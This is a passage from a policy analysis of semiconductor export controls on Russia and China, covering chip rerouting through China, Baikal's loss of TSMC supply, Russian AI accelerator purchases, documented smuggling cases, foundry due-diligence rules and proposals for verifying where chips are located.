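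The historian Chris Miller looked at chips alone in *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, a summary of his April 2024 report. He reports that more than 80 per cent of the chips Russia had bought since the start of the war came directly from China. Tom's Hardware's account of the report, *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China*, puts the share higher. Miller considers smuggling unavoidable. In his view, the controls' biggest failure is that Chinese distributors openly sell Western chips to Russia through normal commercial routes, usually in breach of American law, and that their government does not stop them.

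He also found that Russia was paying nearly twice as much for chips as before the war. At double the price, the same spending buys half as many, so the dollar value of imports can recover while a shortage continues. KSE's average price figures cover war-critical goods, including machine tools and bearings as well as chips. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for these goods, though the premium on chips was among the smallest. Russia's overall premium over world prices stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently.

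Russia's own chip factories could not make up the shortfall. Miller found little evidence that they had raised their output. According to him, they supply much of what the arms industry needs but depend on Western spare parts and materials, which they have continued to import. Parts for chip factories are therefore a possible target for tighter controls, since fewer companies make them than sell ordinary chips.

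### Was Russia resilient?

Feldstein and Brauer (2024), in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, argue that the controls largely failed. They write that Russian supplies of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 but then returned to pre-war levels. They give three reasons. Russian weapons can use ordinary chips like those in washing machines, and engineers add heat sinks and insulation when they cannot get military versions. Traders in third countries supply those chips. And governments, including those of Turkey and China, see more profit in selling to Russia than in isolating it. Feldstein and Brauer consider all three lasting features of the world economy that better policing would not remove.

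KSE cites Ukrainian government estimates that Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and about 115 a month by the end of 2023. If the controls were meant to stop missile production, they failed.

Export controls can still raise costs and reduce output when the goods arrive. Russia's arms industry was expanding fast and needed far more components than in peacetime, so imports at the pre-war level could still leave it short. The right comparison is with what Russia would have bought and built without the controls, which no one can observe. Egorov and colleagues come closest by comparing exposed with unexposed firms, and they found losses even among companies that had taken part in military procurement. This is evidence against the view that rerouting made the sanctions harmless, but it does not show that Russia built fewer missiles, because the military may get scarce parts first.

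India's case also suggests that the leaks are less permanent than Feldstein and Brauer think. Indian sales to Russia of electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras rose from at most $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a threat from the US Treasury, which had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that it might punish those that handled payments for such trade. The same threat has not had a comparable effect on China, which matters far more to Russia's supply.

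### Computing power

Missiles can use old, simple chips, but large AI models need thousands of new, expensive ones. Writing for Carnegie in July 2023, Urusov predicted that the computing power available to Russian companies and state agencies would keep falling. Servers were already scarce, and he doubted that parallel imports, which the Russian government lets retailers bring in without the trademark owner's permission, could make up the shortfall.

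Spending has not followed his forecast. The Russian market for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, reached 62.7 billion roubles (about $760 million) in 2025, according to figures from the Russian analysts TAdviser in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. That was about 20 per cent more than in 2024. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), and cards with Nvidia chips made up around 84 per cent of the units sold. They arrived through unofficial channels in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India. These purchases added to Russia's stock of GPUs, so its total computing power probably grew.

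The kind of GPU matters more than the number. The best-selling model was the RTX 4060, a home gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run small AI models but too little to hold a large language model. A market measured in roubles also grows when prices rise, and prices for the most powerful equipment have risen steeply. Antipov (2026) reported in *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* that by October 2026 a server with Nvidia chips could cost a Russian buyer up to a million dollars, and he attributed the increase to a worldwide shortage as well as to foreign restrictions.

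Sources disagree about whether sanctions stopped data-centre GPUs from reaching Russia. *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, states that sanctions have halted imports of the American chips needed to train AI models, and that Russia's supercomputers date from before the war. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites data from Kodik that put parallel imports of GPU servers in the thousands before a sharp fall. Imports on that scale contradict the claim of a halt, but the two accounts are partly compatible, because traders may have supplied many separate companies without anyone assembling enough new chips for a large supercomputer.

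Russian companies seem to have adapted to the shortage of chips by doing less AI training. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that they can adjust existing models on small groups of GPUs but cannot train large ones from scratch. Its main example is T-Bank, which built its language models on Alibaba's freely available Qwen. This example does not clearly show a chip shortage, because T-Bank says the approach saves up to 90 per cent of the cost, and a company with plenty of GPUs might choose it for that reason.

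Urusov was therefore probably wrong about the total amount of computing power up to 2025 and closer to the truth about servers. The fall in server deliveries in 2026 fits his forecast better, but export controls are not the only possible cause. The worldwide shortage and Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian data centres and supercomputers that year could also have contributed.

After those attacks, President Putin signed a decree that allows Russian companies to use data centres abroad if the security services agree. A company that rents computing power abroad does not need to import chips, so its use of them would not appear in trade statistics. Kazakhstan is one possible location. Its president told Putin in November 2026 that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome there, a month after the Kazakh group Freedom Holding announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. There is no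 public evidence that Russian companies will use those servers, and Freedom's founder has cut his business ties with Russia.

### Sberbank's search for processors

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat language model, has sought Chinese processors instead. Its chief executive, German Gref, said on television in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on them, and travelled to China that month to discuss buying some. A person who knew about the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

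Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely choice. Huawei aims to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, but Chinese technology companies are already competing for them. ByteDance alone has committed $5.6 billion, more than seven times the size of the entire Russian accelerator market in 2025. Even if the Chinese government doesn't object to the sale, Sberbank is a small customer with many others ahead of it.

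The bank has also invested in Russian production, buying 41.9 per cent of the chipmaker Element for 27 billion roubles in January 2026 and later raising its stake to 49.8 per cent, according to Kommersant. In November it presented the prototype of an AI processor that calculates partly with light and performs more than a trillion operations a second. An ordinary gaming card performs over ten times as many. Officials do not expect Russian chips to meet the need yet. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in state systems and critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones, CNews reported.

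## What does the case imply for controls on AI chips and on China?

Baikal's case supports one conclusion about AI chips, which is that a foundry can cut off a customer it recognises. It is less informative about smuggling, because only Baikal sold Baikal's processors, and about China, because China has advanced foundries of its own.

Few authors draw lessons from Baikal. Exovera studied the company mainly to work out who had made its server chips. Urusov treated Baikal as one part of Russian computing, while Miller, the KSE researchers, and Feldstein and Brauer wrote about Russia as a whole. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno compare the controls on China with Cold War controls on the Soviet Union. Any lesson from Baikal for China is therefore an inference, and it holds only where the controls on Russia and China are alike.

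### How the controls on China differ

The United States introduced its main controls on China's AI industry in October 2022, eight months after the Russia rule. They covered advanced chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and key parts of those machines, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials wanted to hold back China's most advanced computing while letting ordinary trade continue. The controls on Russia had the broader aim of weakening its armed forces and main industries, and Taiwan's limits blocked even simple processors.

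The coalition against China is also narrower. Egorov and colleagues counted bans by 35 countries on trade with Russia. For China, the United States relies mainly on a few countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted equivalent restrictions, according to CSIS. Lind and Mastanduno argue that America's partners in Europe and East Asia have more trade with China to lose and feel less threatened by it.

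Sellers also have more at stake in China than they had in Russia, which bought less than one per cent of the world's chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in one quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is about three times what all Russian buyers spent on AI accelerators in 2025.

American policy towards China has also been unstable. After the 2022 limits, Nvidia sold modified chips that fell just below them, and the United States banned those a year later. In 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI accelerator. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, another modified chip, in April 2025, allowed them again in July and then announced a 15 per cent fee on them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

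President Trump later agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 officials began to review applications individually, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

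Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also limiting them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but that the companies had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and gave no reason.

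Baikal, by contrast, has faced a policy of denial since March 2022. A Chinese company can hope that the next change to the controls will favour it, and has good reason to stockpile in case they are tightened instead.

### When a foundry does not recognise its customer

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 after the United States tightened its foreign direct product rule. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a silicon die that TSMC had made. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese fabless company that had ordered a matching chip. TSMC halted its shipments to Sophgo and told the American authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

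Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government sources, put the number of dies at more than two million in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million accelerators before packaging losses. It was also more than 13 times the number of processors that Baikal lost in Taiwan.

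TSMC enforced the controls almost perfectly with Baikal and failed badly with Sophgo. Baikal ordered its own design under its own name. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, so checking its name would have found nothing wrong. TSMC could have discovered more by asking why a small company needed so many large AI dies.

The new rules focus on the chip rather than the customer's name. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 then required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if, for example, a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also report quarterly to the government on some of the companies whose designs they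 manufacture.

Officials enforced the rules less strictly than they were written. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says officials did not fully enforce the restrictions on Chinese shell companies until they reimposed them in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new version narrows the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

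Foundries remain a strong point of control because very few can make advanced chips. TSMC's decision was enough to end supply to both Baikal and Huawei, but Huawei's dies had already left the factory by the time TSMC acted. A mistake at a foundry can release more chips than many smugglers could move.

### How many AI accelerators reach China illegally?

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs reaching restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Neither figure is a direct count, because successful smugglers leave few records.

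Court cases show the methods more clearly. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian server business called EarthMade Computer, on smuggling charges. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others sent servers containing controlled GPUs through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers naming permitted buyers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

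The largest current dispute concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to McGuire, who draws partly on the New York Times, a newly created Singaporean company took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-owned firms abroad. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its main customer was Alibaba. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other firms kept supplying it.

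Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the problem. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling on its own. He did not say how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire considers the most important thing the hearings should have established.

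The smuggling route resembles the one that brings Intel processors to Russia. AI accelerators are easier to track in one respect, since they are expensive and their main buyers are data centres. But the profit from smuggling them is much larger.

### What 1,000 chips can do

The harm from a leak depends on what the buyer wants the chips for. If a missile needs ten controlled chips, a smuggler who delivers 1,000 ordinary chips supplies enough for 100 missiles, nearly a month of Russian production at the rate Ukraine estimated for late 2023.

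Suppose a company needs 100,000 accelerators for 90 days to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. With 1,000 accelerators, the same training would take 9,000 days, or almost 25 years. These numbers are invented, but a frontier developer does need a very large number of chips at once, while a weapons maker can use each small parcel as it arrives.

Smuggling can still supply large numbers of chips. Kovar reports that Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. If each held eight accelerators, 1,000 accelerators would cost about $35 million, and the $300 million in the indictment would buy around 8,500. At the same price, the reported flow of $1 billion in three months would buy some 28,000. A year at that rate would provide enough for the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster if a single company received them all. Real prices vary, and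 Rajaraman and colleagues note that some of the EarthMade servers had gaming cards.

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one. A leak of chips too small to matter to a frontier developer could be enough for an army or intelligence service that wants to use an existing model.

A Chinese company can also rent accelerators abroad without importing any. The November 2026 rule restricts this by requiring a licence for chips that the supplier knows will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and operators must add together data centres that they link into one system. The rule also requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

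### Checking where chips are

Officials cannot tell from a sales document where a chip is a year later. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine several ways to find out. In one, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

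The method works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it cannot find those in a warehouse or on a ship. An owner can also slow the replies to hide a chip's position, or use faster connections to make the chip seem closer to an approved site. Each millisecond of uncertainty in the timing lets an owner misstate the chip's distance by about 100 kilometres of optical fibre.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose to reduce this uncertainty by building a 5G radio into the same package as the GPU. In their simulations, the system rejected every attempt to relay signals from 300 kilometres away, while default 5G did so only at 2,000 kilometres. They have not built the hardware, and it could not help with accelerators already sold.

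Nvidia has developed a service called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggling. It is voluntary, and the operator can remove the software, so it is least useful against the people most likely to cheat. Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into chips, arguing in 2025 that hackers could exploit them. That objection applies more strongly to systems that can disable a chip than to those that only report its location.

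Physical inspection avoids some of these problems but needs careful inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly sent the real servers to China, then filled a site with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers. A cheaper alternative is to pick chips at random and require their owners to deliver them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would need a central register of chips and their owners, which doesn't yet exist.

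A bill called the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Such checks would have made no difference to the processors that Baikal lost in 2022, because they never left Taiwan.

### Why China can replace more than Russia

China can make much more advanced chips than Russia, whose best plant works at 90 nm. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, although American controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from going below 14 or 16 nm. SMIC did not have the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading foundries use, so it used older deep ultraviolet machines and printed each complex pattern as a series of simpler ones. This adds steps and makes defects more likely, but TSMC had used the same approach for its early 7 nm chips.

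China can make advanced chips at home but still depends on foreign equipment. SMIC's most important machines came from the Dutch firm ASML, so its success was only partly domestic substitution. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the type SMIC relies on.

State money alone does not explain why China's chip industry is ahead of Russia's. China gave the third round of its national chip fund 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) in 2024, not far above the $38.3 billion that Russia announced in 2022. But China had been building its industry with such funds since 2014, and its local governments and large private companies also invest. China also has more engineers. Huawei reported about 113,000 employees in research and development in 2024, while Baikal's chief executive said there were about ten senior physical design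 engineers in all of Russia.

Market size matters just as much. ByteDance's $5.6 billion commitment to Huawei's chips is hundreds of times larger than Baikal's biggest commercial contract, worth about $12 million. Orders on that scale can pay for new designs and for the early, inefficient production that Baikal could not afford.

Huawei's target of 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 would be far beyond anything Russia could make. Huawei may not meet it, however, and the chips are weaker than Nvidia's. By the two companies' specifications, an Ascend 950PR performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H200, so 750,000 would equal roughly 375,000 H200s on that measure. McGuire projected in late 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide only a few per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

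Russia and China both lost access to foreign suppliers, but China already had a working chip industry to expand. We therefore cannot infer from Baikal's failure to find a Russian factory whether China will succeed.

### Do the controls limit China's computing power?

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Smuggling is also evidence of the shortage, since buyers would not need intermediaries and false papers if equally good chips were easy to buy in China.

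Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie take the opposite view in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). They argue that Chinese companies both obtain restricted chips and learn to do more with permitted ones. Their main example is Tencent, which used H20s, legal at the time, for its model Hunyuan-Large. Better software reduces the computing power needed for a given result, so a limit on hardware restricts these companies somewhat less each year. But a company with more chips can use the same software improvements to train a better model. The argument therefore weakens the claim that controls can keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability more than it weakens the claim that they preserve an American lead.

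Lind and Mastanduno base their criticism on CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. They find that its lists of restricted technology grew over time, which made enforcement harder and gave members more reason to defect. The Soviet Union still obtained much of the technology through smuggling, spying and third countries. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets milling machinery that investigators linked to quieter submarine propellers.

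According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it acquired. They expect controls to work less well against China because its companies can make good use of such technology. They cite Huawei, which American sanctions were supposed to cripple but which recovered with its own chips and operating system.

CoCom's controls had mixed results. In 1978 a Pentagon official estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. A lead of that length in AI could span more than one generation of chips. Whether it would justify the controls depends on what the United States did with the time and how much the controls strained its alliances.

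### Do controls bring Russia and China together?

Critics also argue that the controls backfire by giving Russia and China a common interest in technology free of American influence. Some Russian companies have turned to Chinese technology. Tramplin built its Irtysh processor on a design from the Chinese company Loongson, and Sberbank has looked to China for AI chips. The controls on Russia contributed to this by removing the suppliers that these companies would otherwise have used.

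The same argument explains China's own policy less well. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. The United States did not impose major restrictions on ZTE and Huawei until 2018, or on the wider AI industry until 2022. The controls therefore did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have sped it up, particularly by giving companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. China's limits on H200 imports in 2026 suggest that the policy would continue even if the United States allowed more sales.

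A shared interest has not made China a dependable supplier to Russia either, as Sberbank's inconclusive talks about AI chips suggest.
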